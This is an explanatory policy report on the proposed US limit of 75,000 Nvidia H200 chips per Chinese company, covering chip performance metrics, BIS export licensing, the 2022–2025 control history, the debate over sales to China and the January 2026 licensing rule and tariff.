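# The Proposed US Limit of 75,000 Nvidia H200 Chips per Chinese Company

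## The H200 chip and how US export licences work

In March 2026, Hawkins and King reported in Bloomberg's *US considers capping Nvidia H200 chips at 75,000 per Chinese customer* that US officials had discussed limiting each Chinese company to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. The limit would have added to the existing US government conditions on such sales, and comparable chips from Nvidia's American rival AMD would have counted towards it.

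The H200 is an AI accelerator, a chip built to do the calculations that AI models require. Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use, marketed it as the most powerful chip in its Hopper generation, which preceded Blackwell. Shipping an H200 from the United States to China requires a licence from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which decides on export licences. The effect of a 75,000-chip limit depends on what each chip can do and what a licence permits.

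### What an AI accelerator does

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. To run the model, a chip arranges the weights in one table and the input (text turned into numbers) in another, then multiplies the two, an operation called matrix multiplication. According to Nvidia's documentation for programmers, multiplying a table of M rows and K columns by a table of K rows and N columns takes M × N × K steps, each consisting of one multiplication and one addition. Most of these steps don't depend on one another, so an accelerator has thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time.

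Training sets the weights. Developers feed the model text, measure how wrong its predictions are, and work back through the same multiplications to calculate how each weight should change. They repeat this over trillions of words. During training, the chip processes large batches of text at once, which keeps its arithmetic units busy, so their speed largely determines how long training takes.

Running a finished model, called inference, depends heavily on how fast the chip can read its memory. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again for each one. A model with 70 billion weights of one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. Generating one token for one user requires about 140 billion operations, which an H200 at its rated speed finishes in less than a tenth of a millisecond. Reading the 70 gigabytes from the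 H200's memory, at 4.8 terabytes a second, takes about 15 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units would be idle for nearly all of that time.

The usual remedy is to serve many users together, so that the chip reads the weights once for all of them. But each user's conversation also takes up memory, so the size of the memory matters as well as its bandwidth, the rate at which data moves in and out. Nvidia lists the same arithmetic speed for the H200 and its predecessor, the H100, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and 4.8 terabytes a second of bandwidth, compared with the H100's 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes a second. On a 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2, Nvidia measured the H200 as 1.9 times faster, with the H200 handling 32 requests at a time and the H100 only 8. This is a vendor's benchmark on a task that suits the newer chip, and the gain on the older GPT-3 was 1.6 times.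 Both gains came entirely from the H200's larger and faster memory.

Links between chips matter because the largest models don't fit on one chip and developers train them on thousands of chips that have to exchange results after every round of calculation. Slow links leave chips idle until those results arrive. An H200 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with other chips in the same server. AMD's equivalent, the MI325X, has seven links of 128 gigabytes a second, almost the same in total. A Blackwell chip can exchange twice as much as an H200.

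### Total processing performance

US export rules compress a chip's arithmetic speed into one number, total processing performance (TPP): trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each of the numbers that the chip multiplies. It belongs in the formula because shorter numbers are quicker to multiply. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, and either way the TPP comes out the same:

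990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

Where a chip's results differ from one bit length to another, the highest counts.

Nvidia's data sheets list the H200's speed as 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, double the figure that belongs in the TPP formula. The listed speed assumes sparsity, which means that the developer has set half of the model's weights to zero in a regular pattern and the chip skips them. TPP counts the dense speed, without skipping, which Qualcomm (2025), another chip designer, regards as the hardware's true performance. Multiplying the listed figure by 16 gives a TPP of almost 32,000 and puts the H200 in the wrong class of chip.

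The same calculation works for the other chips. AMD lists a dense speed of 1,307.4 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the MI325X, which gives a TPP of about 20,900. That is just under the ceiling of 21,000 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule that opened a path for H200 sales. For the B200, a Blackwell chip, Nvidia lists the speed of an eight-chip board as 36,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second with sparsity. That is 18,000 trillion dense, or 2,250 trillion per chip. The H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. It is a modified H100 with fewer cores, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress. The usual figure for its dense 16-bit speed is 148 trillion operations a second.

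| Chip | Dense 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | about 2,400 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 990 | about 15,800 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | about 20,900 | 256 GB | 6.0 TB/s |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | about 36,000 | about 180 GB | about 8 TB/s |

Hawkins and King wrote that the H200 has six times the computational capabilities of any chip the Trump administration had previously authorised for China. They were comparing it with the H20, which BIS approved for sale there in August 2025. The H200's TPP of 15,800 is between six and seven times the H20's 2,400, but TPP measures only arithmetic, and the H200's memory bandwidth is just a fifth higher. "Six times" is therefore a fair description of what the H200 adds for training, but probably overstates what it adds for a company that mainly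 wants to run finished models.

The H200 is also less powerful than the best chips American companies can buy. A B200 has more than twice its TPP. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, was moving into full production in 2026. Its preliminary specifications (17,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second) give a TPP of 140,000, nearly nine times the H200's.

### From application to shipment

The exporter, such as Nvidia or AMD, applies for the licence to ship goods out of the United States. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*, the regulation on how the government processes applications, the exporter also becomes the licensee. It is responsible for the licence's conditions and must inform the buyer in writing of those that apply to the buyer. A licence described in the news as being for Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, is legally an exporter's licence to ship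 to Alibaba.

Once BIS registers an application, it has 9 days to check the paperwork and either settle the case itself or refer it to other departments. Defense, Energy and State may each review any application. A department has 30 days to recommend approving the application, with or without conditions, or denying it. If it doesn't send a recommendation with reasons in that time, BIS treats the department as having no objection.

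When the departments disagree, the chair of the interagency Operating Committee decides within 14 days. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to a more senior committee, then to a board under the Commerce Secretary, and finally to the President. The deadlines for all these stages add up to 90 days, which is the official limit for settling an application or sending it to the President. Applications can take longer because the 90 days exclude time BIS spends negotiating conditions with the applicant, running a check on the buyer or waiting for assurances from the buyer's government. If BIS intends to refuse an application, it has to tell the applicant why, and what changes (if any) would make it reconsider. The applicant then has 20 days to respond.

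The regulations set a licensing policy for each kind of export. Under a presumption of denial, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally refuses an application unless the applicant shows why the sale should be an exception. Under case-by-case review, officials judge each application on its merits, with no promise of approval. In January 2026, BIS moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau, as long as the exporter supplies a set of certifications. Applications without them still face a presumption of denial.

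The two policies differ less than their names suggest. BIS clarified in October 2023 that it can still approve individual applications under a presumption of denial, according to the Congressional Research Service. Part of the practical difference is in how many companies apply. BIS expected its January rule to bring in about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that exporters are more likely to apply when refusal isn't the default.

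An approved licence permits an export, but the exporter may never use it. For physical goods, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets a maximum quantity and dollar value. The licence normally lasts four years. For a sale to go ahead in that time, the buyer has to place an order, the exporter has to find the chips, and the Chinese government has to let them in. BIS can suspend or revoke a licence without notice, and can order back a shipment already on its way. Exporters have to keep their licences on file even if they never used them.

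This means that several different figures can circulate for the same buyer at the same time. In early March 2026, for example, Alibaba and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had privately told Nvidia that they would like more than 150,000 H200s each, according to Hawkins and King. A formal application to BIS may be for a different quantity. Washington had by then approved only a small number of chips for the whole of China. On deliveries, Nvidia had just told investors that it was getting no data centre revenue from China. The 75,000 figure was a ceiling that officials were discussing for future approvals.

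### Limits on quality, on the total and on each buyer

A government can allow some chip sales to a rival country while limiting the quality of each chip, the total number sold to the country, or the number sold to any one buyer. By March 2026, US officials had imposed or were considering all three kinds of limit for the H200.

Quality is the easiest to check, since a laboratory can test a sample. A TPP ceiling keeps the B200 out of China and lets the H200 in. But a buyer can make up for worse chips by buying more of them. On paper, seven H20s do slightly more arithmetic than one H200, although the buyer has to house, power and link all seven, and some speed is lost when the work is split between them.

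A total limit closes that gap for the country as a whole. Hawkins and King reported that the Trump administration had earlier capped China's total at one million H200s. This cap is separate from the January rule's 50% ratio, which ties exports of a product to the amount shipped for use in the United States. The cap doesn't control how the chips are divided among Chinese companies. In principle, one company could take most of the million and put them in a single cluster, which would be among the largest supercomputers in the world. This was one reason officials also discussed limits for individual companies.

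A per-customer cap restricts the biggest buyers, and its effect on a country's total depends on how many buyers there are. At 75,000 chips each, fourteen companies would be needed to reach the overall limit of one million. Most of the applications in early 2026 came from a handful of Chinese technology giants. If four of them had bought up to the cap, they would have received 300,000 chips, so the cap could have reduced China's total more than the overall limit did.

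A cap on the number of chips also ignores differences in their computing power. A company that filled its allowance with MI325Xs would get about a third more TPP than one that filled it with H200s. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, avoided this problem by allocating total computing power to each company in most countries outside a group of close US partners, according to the Congressional Research Service. The allocations never applied to China because exports there faced a presumption of denial. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

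BIS could apply a 75,000-chip cap without a new regulation. Every chip licence already specifies the parties and a quantity, so officials could keep a running total for each Chinese company and stop approving licences once the total reached the limit.

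## From the first chip controls to the H200 decision, 2022 to December 2025

For three years before the H200 decision, the US government repeatedly tightened its limits on the chips China could buy, and Nvidia kept designing new chips to comply.

### Controls and redesigned chips, 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences for sales to China of advanced AI chips and much of the equipment needed to make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave mainly military reasons in its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). It said China used such technology to build weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. The controls covered Nvidia's 2020 A100 chip and anything more capable, including the H100.

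The 2022 limits depended partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia therefore made the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 for China with slower links. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the gap that had allowed these chips by basing the limits on a chip's total processing performance (TPP) and its TPP relative to its size, according to the Congressional Research Service. Nvidia then made the H20, which has slower arithmetic but still has fast memory, so it is much better suited to running finished models than to training them.

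### The H20 in 2025

On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China too. Nvidia (2025) told investors that the government had cited the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer, and that the requirement would last for the "indefinite future". The company had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter. It couldn't ship another $2.5 billion's worth, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

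The administration changed its mind in July. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and said that the US had to take market share from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). Five months later, he defended selling the much faster H200 for largely the same reasons.

BIS issued H20 licences in August, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. The legal basis was doubtful because, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out, the Constitution forbids export taxes and a federal statute bars BIS from charging fees for licences. Later that month, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had expressed an "expectation" of the money but hadn't published a regulation requiring it, according to Fortune (2025).

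By then the Chinese government was the bigger obstacle to sales. In July, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, hidden ways to spy on the chips or switch them off. Nvidia denied that the chips had any. In August the government urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, and in September it ordered them to stop buying some Nvidia processors. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its February 2026 annual report, puts total H20 revenue under the August licences at about $60 million. H20 revenue had been over seventy times as high in the quarter when sales stopped.

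*Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that some White House officials concluded the H20's failure had helped Huawei by removing a competitor. They began looking for a chip good enough that the Chinese government would let it in.

### The decision of 8 December 2025

Nvidia had designed a reduced Blackwell chip for China, the B30A. Trump turned it down in November, saying that only the United States would have the most advanced chips. Some officials then saw the H200 as a compromise.

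On 8 December, Trump (2025) announced in *Donald J. Trump Truth Social Post 04:29 PM EST 12/08/25* that Nvidia could ship H200s to "approved customers" in China and other countries, under conditions that protected national security. The US government would receive 25%, but only later worked out how to collect it. Trump said that China's president, Xi Jinping, had "responded positively", and complained that the Biden administration had made American companies build "degraded" products that nobody wanted. AMD and Intel could sell on the same terms. Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits. Trump didn't say how many chips he would allow.

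Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) gives the fullest account of the reasoning, based on one unnamed person. According to that person, officials had considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to selling it every model to flood the market and overwhelm Huawei. They believed that selling nothing would help Huawei win customers in China. Selling everything would have ended American buyers' exclusive access to the newest chips. Under the compromise, American customers would be able to buy chips about 18 months ahead of those available to Chinese customers.

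Huawei's progress reportedly persuaded them that the risk was acceptable. Officials had studied its CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910C chips, and found that it performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which links 72 Blackwells. They had also concluded that Huawei could make a few million 910Cs in 2026, the person told Bloomberg. In June 2025 the US government had estimated that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year.

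### How close Huawei was to Nvidia

A single 910C is clearly weaker than an H200. Its TPP is 12,032 and its memory bandwidth 3.2 terabytes a second, which is about three quarters of the H200's speed and two thirds of its bandwidth. The gap in practice is probably wider. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed 60% as well as an H100, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), the most detailed case against the administration's view of Huawei. (CFR is the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.)

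Huawei does better when whole systems are compared. On paper, 384 Ascend 910Cs have a combined TPP of about 4.6 million, against roughly 2.6 million for 72 Blackwells. The officials' finding is therefore believable even if Huawei's system loses a good deal of its speed in use. But Huawei needs more than five times as many chips to reach that total, so the number it can make is what matters for China as a whole.

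Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei could make varied enormously. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, thought Huawei might have enough silicon for far more chips in 2025 than it could finish, because it was short of high-bandwidth memory, which the US had restricted in December 2024. Huawei also had an unknown stock of older parts from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, which had made nearly three million pieces of silicon for Ascend chips in 2023 and 2024, in breach of US controls.

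| Year | Source of the estimate | Huawei AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 |
| 2025 | SemiAnalysis | 200,000 to 300,000 |
| 2025 | People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000 to 400,000 |
| 2025 | CFR, high case | 800,000 |
| 2026 | CFR, median case | 1 million |
| 2026 | CFR, high case | 2 million |
| 2026 | US officials, according to Bloomberg | "a few million" |

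Even in CFR's high case, Huawei's 2026 output would have only about 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's. The officials' higher figure wouldn't raise this share much. CFR estimates that three million H200s would have about 9% of the computing power of Nvidia's 2026 output. Three million 910Cs, which are three quarters as fast, would have about 7%.

CFR also found that Huawei's published plans don't include a chip better than the H200 until the end of 2027, and that the two chips due in 2026 have a lower TPP than the 910C. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from ITIF, a technology policy think tank that supported the sales, argues that comparing individual chips misses Huawei's strategy of winning with very large systems. Huawei's Atlas 950, planned for 2026, links 8,192 chips, and ITIF says it will have 6.7 times the processing power of the Nvidia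 system due that year. CFR calculates that Huawei could build only about 600 of these systems by the end of 2027.

The officials could have been right that Huawei's best system matched Nvidia's and still wrong to treat Huawei as a comparable supplier. China's total computing power depends far more on the number of systems than on the performance of the best one, and CFR's evidence about that number is much stronger than a single comparison between two machines.

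### Would Chinese developers stay dependent on US technology?

The first argument for selling H200s to China is that it would give Chinese developers a reason to keep using Nvidia's software. Programmers write for Nvidia's chips using CUDA, a set of tools that only Nvidia's chips support and that the most popular AI programming frameworks are built to work with. Huawei's equivalent is called CANN. Moving between the two is slow and expensive, so ITIF argues that a company that switches to Huawei may never come back.

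The lock-in is real, but it doesn't obviously require new sales. After three years of controls, Chinese companies still trained their models overwhelmingly on American chips, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that opposed large exports. They had old stockpiles and smuggled chips, and some used American chips in data centres abroad. Huawei's software was also prone to faults, especially in large clusters.

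A harder problem for the argument is that the Chinese government could understand it too. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Wang and Delach's survey of Chinese commentary on the H200, found state media warning that Nvidia uses CUDA to lock customers in. Commentators also pointed to the H20. Washington had approved the chip and Chinese companies had built systems around it, but in April 2025 Washington stopped the sales without warning. Dependence gives the US leverage only if it can cut off supplies, and that power also gives Chinese officials a reason to keep their companies from becoming dependent.

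But Chinese companies wanted the chips. Alibaba and Tencent, two of the country's largest technology groups, were reportedly lobbying their government for access. How far Beijing was willing to overrule its own industry would therefore largely determine whether sales deepened China's dependence.

### Would Huawei lose revenue and customers?

The second premise is that every H200 order from China takes an order away from Huawei, which would leave Huawei with less money for research and fewer customers to find faults in its products. ITIF cited Beijing's treatment of the H20 as evidence. It argued that the Chinese government had blocked a useful American chip to protect its own chipmakers, so the US ban had been giving them the protection Beijing wanted.

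H200 exports would reduce Huawei's revenue only if Huawei had chips to spare. The Institute for Progress argued that it had none, since China couldn't make enough AI chips to meet demand. If so, H200s would add to whatever Huawei produced, and its revenue would hardly change. The Chinese government could also require companies to buy domestic chips. In *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, Phillips-Robins (2025) wrote that the government had already signalled it would do this and let in foreign chips to fill the gap.

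The disagreement depends on how many chips Huawei can make. If it could make three million 910Cs in 2026, they would equal about 2.3 million H200s in TPP. The Institute for Progress expected Chinese companies to buy more than two million H200s in a year if they could, so Huawei's supply would roughly match demand, and Nvidia would be taking sales from Huawei. If Huawei made one million chips, CFR's median estimate, both companies could sell their chips in China. The administration's argument therefore holds only if Huawei can make about as many chips as its officials believed, and the public estimates don't support that.

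Sacks soon had doubts. On 12 December, four days after the announcement, he told Bloomberg Television, "They're rejecting our chips." He said the idea had been to take market share from Huawei by selling China "lagging" chips, but he thought the Chinese government had worked this out and wanted "semiconductor independence".

Sacks had less evidence that China was "rejecting" the H200 than his remark suggests. He later said that he had meant a *Financial Times* report that China was going to make buyers explain why domestic chips wouldn't meet their needs. This would restrict purchases without banning them, and Beijing had neither accepted nor rejected the H200 in public, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025). Bloomberg also reported that China was considering up to $70 billion in support for its chip industry. CFR thought that China's earlier refusal of the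 H20 was almost certainly a bargaining tactic to obtain better chips. The Chinese government approved some H200 purchases in 2026, so "rejecting" was at least premature.

If Sacks was right, though, he had undermined his own argument, because Beijing could protect Huawei's sales whatever Washington offered by controlling which chips Chinese companies may buy. It could then let in just enough H200s to cover what Huawei couldn't make.

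### Would the US lead last?

Supporters of the sale answered that China would get old technology because the H200's basic design dates from 2022. ITIF added that the income from China would pay for Nvidia's research into later chips. Bloomberg's analysts estimated that H200 sales in China would reach $10 billion a year if Beijing allowed them, less than 5% of Nvidia's total revenue of $216 billion in the year to January 2026.

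The Institute for Progress argued that the H200's age did not matter in practice. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful AI clusters that companies had publicly documented ran mainly on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. Nvidia advertised the newer Blackwell chips as having 30 times the H200's performance at running models, but the institute found that this compared Blackwell at its best with the H200 at its worst. After adjusting for price, it found the two nearly equal on many such tasks. For training, it calculated that a Chinese company could match an American supercomputer by buying more H200s, at about 50% extra cost.

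On that view, an 18-month gap between chips is poor protection. The institute estimated that without exports or smuggling, the US would obtain 21 to 49 times as much new computing power as China in 2026, depending on whether developers use Blackwell's faster 4-bit arithmetic. With unlimited H200 sales, the US advantage would fall to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. These ratios cover only chips made in 2026, not those already installed. They also depend heavily on how much China would spend, so the predicted fall in the US advantage is more reliable than the exact ratios.

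CFR modelled sales of three million H200s to China in 2026 and found that they would add more computing power that year than China's own factories could produce annually until 2028 or 2029. Chinese cloud companies might then have enough chips to build large data centres abroad and compete with American ones, which would work against the aim of making American technology the world standard.

ITIF replied that China didn't need the chips. It said that China had about a quarter of the world's computing capacity, against 44% for the US, and that a boom in data centre construction had left China with a surplus. China also has plenty of electricity, and ITIF cited the heads of Microsoft and Nvidia, who had said that electricity limited AI more than chips did.

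Chinese AI companies, however, said they were short of chips. "Money has never been the problem for us," DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024, blaming the ban on advanced chips instead. A Tencent cloud executive, Wang Qi, called the lack of chips and computing resources its most severe problem in May 2025, and DeepSeek raised the shortage again in a technical paper that December. Both accounts could be true if the idle capacity consists of chips that are too weak or too scattered for large models, but ITIF gives no breakdown. The companies' statements are better evidence than a national total of whether leading developers were short of computing power, though the companies had an interest in complaining because they wanted the controls lifted.

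Critics also objected that the same computing power could serve the Chinese military. Later in December, two senior Democrats, Congressman Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, demanded the administration's licensing records. In their letter, they quoted the Justice Department's own recent description of such chips as "integral to modern military applications" (Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute*, 2025).

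Most of the alarming projections assumed sales in the millions. Phillips-Robins argued that the number of chips mattered far more than the type. In his view, a couple of hundred thousand H200s would help their buyers but leave the US with a large lead, and many would replace chips that Chinese developers would otherwise have smuggled or used remotely. Several million could upend the competition. He expected the Trump administration to approve far fewer chips than it announced, as it had with sales to the Gulf. In May 2025 Trump had promised Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates partnerships involving millions of Nvidia chips, but six months later the Commerce Department had approved 35,000.

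## The January 2026 rule: conditions, testing and the 25% charge

Two documents in mid-January 2026 supplied most of the details missing from Trump's December 2025 announcement of H200 sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule, in force from 15 January, that set conditions for export licences. A proclamation Trump signed on 14 January put a 25% tariff on certain AI chips entering the United States.

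The rule's only limit on quantity is the 50% ratio. It includes neither the proposed limit of 75,000 chips per Chinese company nor the reported limit of one million for China as a whole.

### Which chips and buyers qualify

To get case-by-case review, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well inside both limits, AMD's MI325X is only just inside the TPP limit, and Nvidia's B200 exceeds both. The bandwidth figure includes all memory the chip reads directly, even outside its package, so a designer can't get under the limit by moving memory there.

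Exporters also have to report how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips, how much memory it has and how much power it draws, but the rule sets no maximum for any of these. Unlike the H800, an H200 sold under the January rule keeps its full-speed links, which makes it more useful in a large training cluster.

BIS limited the rule to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, which discourages Nvidia from designing another chip for China that just fits the limits. The ratio has a similar effect, because a chip with no American sales has an export ceiling of zero.

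The easier policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Shipments directly from a factory in Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial, as do transfers between companies inside China. So on paper, a company that has bought H200s can't simply pass them on to a rival, which matters for any limit on individual buyers.

Chinese companies' data centres in other countries also remain under a presumption of denial. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence wherever they are (Tech Times, *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole*, 2026). In a CFR commentary, *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, McGuire argues that this restriction keeps Chinese cloud companies from using American chips to compete with American cloud companies abroad, but has the drawback that every H200 they buy will be used in China. The January rule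 left Chinese companies free to rent computing power in foreign-owned data centres, a gap that the Commerce Department moved to narrow in November (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

### The 50% ratio

Exports of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half the amount shipped to customers in the United States for use there. If Nvidia has shipped 2 million H200s for US use, it can export up to 1 million to China and Macau. The count runs from the chip's first commercial shipment in the US to the date of the licence application, so the limit rises as more H200s go to American users.

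The rule's preamble describes the ratio in terms of shipments, while the regulation itself uses aggregate TPP. For a single model the result is the same. At 15,800 TPP per chip, two million H200s have a combined TPP of about 31.6 billion, and half of that is the TPP of one million H200s. The wording would matter if an exporter could pool its models, because it could then use large US sales of a newer chip to justify exporting more of an older one. The regulation seems to rule this out by comparing exports with US shipments of "the same advanced computing commodities", which the law firm Covington (2026) takes to mean identical chips.

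Nvidia doesn't publish its sales by model, so outsiders have had to estimate the ceiling. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), and *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, both start from the research group Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper chips by the end of 2025. They assume that roughly half were H200s and differ mainly on how many of those stayed in the United States. McGuire treats about the same number of H200s as US sales alone, so his ceiling is probably too high.

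| Source | H200s sold | Share used in the US | H200s allowed to China and Macau |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP | about 2.1 million | 75% | about 787,500 |
| CNAS | about 2 million | 85% | about 850,000 |
| McGuire | about 2 million | all | about 1 million |

The rule could allow more than these figures because each product has its own ceiling. CNAS calculates that if the administration licensed every chip that now qualifies, including the H100, China could buy computing power equal to that of 2.3 million H200s.

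The ceiling can rise, but probably not by much. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that it would rise by 150,000 chips a quarter at first, based on Hopper production in 2024. That would require about 300,000 new US shipments a quarter. By IFP's figures, Nvidia sold only 23,000 H100s and H200s combined in the last quarter of 2025, because customers had moved on to Blackwell. At that pace, the ceiling would rise by fewer than 12,000 chips a quarter.

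BIS can also approve sales that exceed the ratio, although the exporter loses case-by-case review and faces a presumption of denial. BIS issued the rule without public consultation and could change it the same way, so CNAS regards it as a statement of current policy. Because the ratio counts chips exported, an unused licence shouldn't count towards the ceiling.

### Who may use the chips

The exporter has to confirm that the chips aren't for military or military-intelligence users, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. Under US export rules, military end users include armed forces, national police and any organisation whose activities are intended to support military uses. Companies on BIS's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that the US regards as a security concern, can't take part in the sale. None of these users may have remote access to the chips either.

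The Pentagon keeps a separate list of alleged Chinese military companies, which includes Tencent, one of the most likely customers. Being on that list doesn't automatically disqualify a buyer.

Many of the likely buyers are cloud companies that rent out computing power, so the rule also requires information about their customers. The exporter must obtain a description of how the buyer checks who its customers are and of the physical security at the site. It must also give BIS a list of the customers expected to use the chips remotely who are located in, or have a parent company in, China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela. For a Chinese cloud company, that list could include nearly all its customers.

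A buyer that rents out the chips faces two more restrictions. It can't transfer the weights of a model trained on them to a user not named in the licence, unless BIS authorises the transfer. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on other hardware. The buyer also can't give a barred user remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips. Some companies, such as Alibaba, publish many of their models for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition on weights would seem to stop such a company from publishing a model it had trained on licensed H200s, though the rule doesn't discuss this.

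BIS says it will routinely check the exporter's certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate", but many of them would be hard to check. CNAS points out that Huawei probably obtained its nearly three million pieces of TSMC silicon by using another Chinese company, Sophgo, as a front. Chinese law also requires companies to help the military and security services, so a cloud company might not be free to refuse them as customers or report them to Washington.

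Screening out organisations that look military would also miss many suppliers to China's military. A Center for Security and Emerging Technology study cited by CNAS found that nearly three quarters of the organisations that had won several AI contracts from China's military were civilian firms reporting no state ownership.

Once the chips are in China, the US has little leverage over the buyer. IAPS notes that the H200 has no remote off switch, and that a company which has already received hundreds of thousands of chips won't be very worried about losing the next licence. Licensing smaller batches would make the threat of refusing further licences more effective. CNAS suggests requiring technology that reports a chip's location, which Nvidia has reportedly begun to develop. This could reveal that a chip had been moved to a military site, but not that a military user was logging in from elsewhere.

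The conditions still give Nvidia a reason to turn down obviously risky buyers and give BIS grounds to refuse or revoke a licence. But they depend on a Chinese company's willingness to report on its own customers.

### Testing before export

An independent laboratory in the United States has to test H200s before they are exported to China. The lab must have its headquarters in the US, and no company from China or any other country under a US arms embargo may control it. It can't have a financial stake in the exporter, the buyer or anyone else involved in the sale, or earn anything from the export except its testing fee.

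A lab must test every shipment, but it can choose a representative sample of chips from each batch. It measures the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed, and confirms that none exceeds the figure in the licence application. The exporter sends the lab's certificate to BIS before shipping. BIS can disqualify a lab at any time and for any reason, and an exporter using that lab loses case-by-case review until it finds another.

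The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), described the test as verifying the product's "performance and security", but the regulation lists only technical specifications. A test could catch a faster chip in a shipment labelled as H200s, or an H200 that Nvidia had quietly improved. It can't show who will use the chip or what for. Since the H200 is mass-produced and its specifications are well known, the test adds only modest protection. It also brings the chips into the United States, where the government can tax them.

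### How the 25% charge works

The proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), puts a 25% tariff on a narrow group of chips when they enter the United States. It doesn't tax exports or mention China's H200 orders.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so without the BIS rule Nvidia could ship chips to Chinese customers directly from Asia. To qualify for case-by-case review, Nvidia has to bring the chips to the US for testing before sending them to China, and the importer owes 25% of their value. When Nvidia announced its first H200 licence in February, it said the shipments were subject to inspection in the US and a 25% duty, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Gets US License For Small Amount of H200 Exports To China*.

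Two provisions keep Nvidia from avoiding the charge. Importers can normally claim back most of a tariff if they re-export the goods, but the proclamation doesn't allow this refund, called drawback, for these chips. The BIS rule also requires testing to take place in the "customs territory" of the United States. This appears to exclude foreign-trade zones, which are US sites where companies can handle and re-export goods without paying duty.

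The tariff applies to chips in two technical ranges. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), the first range is a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 with a memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes a second, and the second is a TPP of 20,800 to 21,100 with a bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200. The H200 falls in the first range and the MI325X in the second. The tariff doesn't apply to the H100 because its memory bandwidth is too low.

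| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Eligible for case-by-case review? | Subject to the tariff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | about 15,800 | 3,350 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | No | No |

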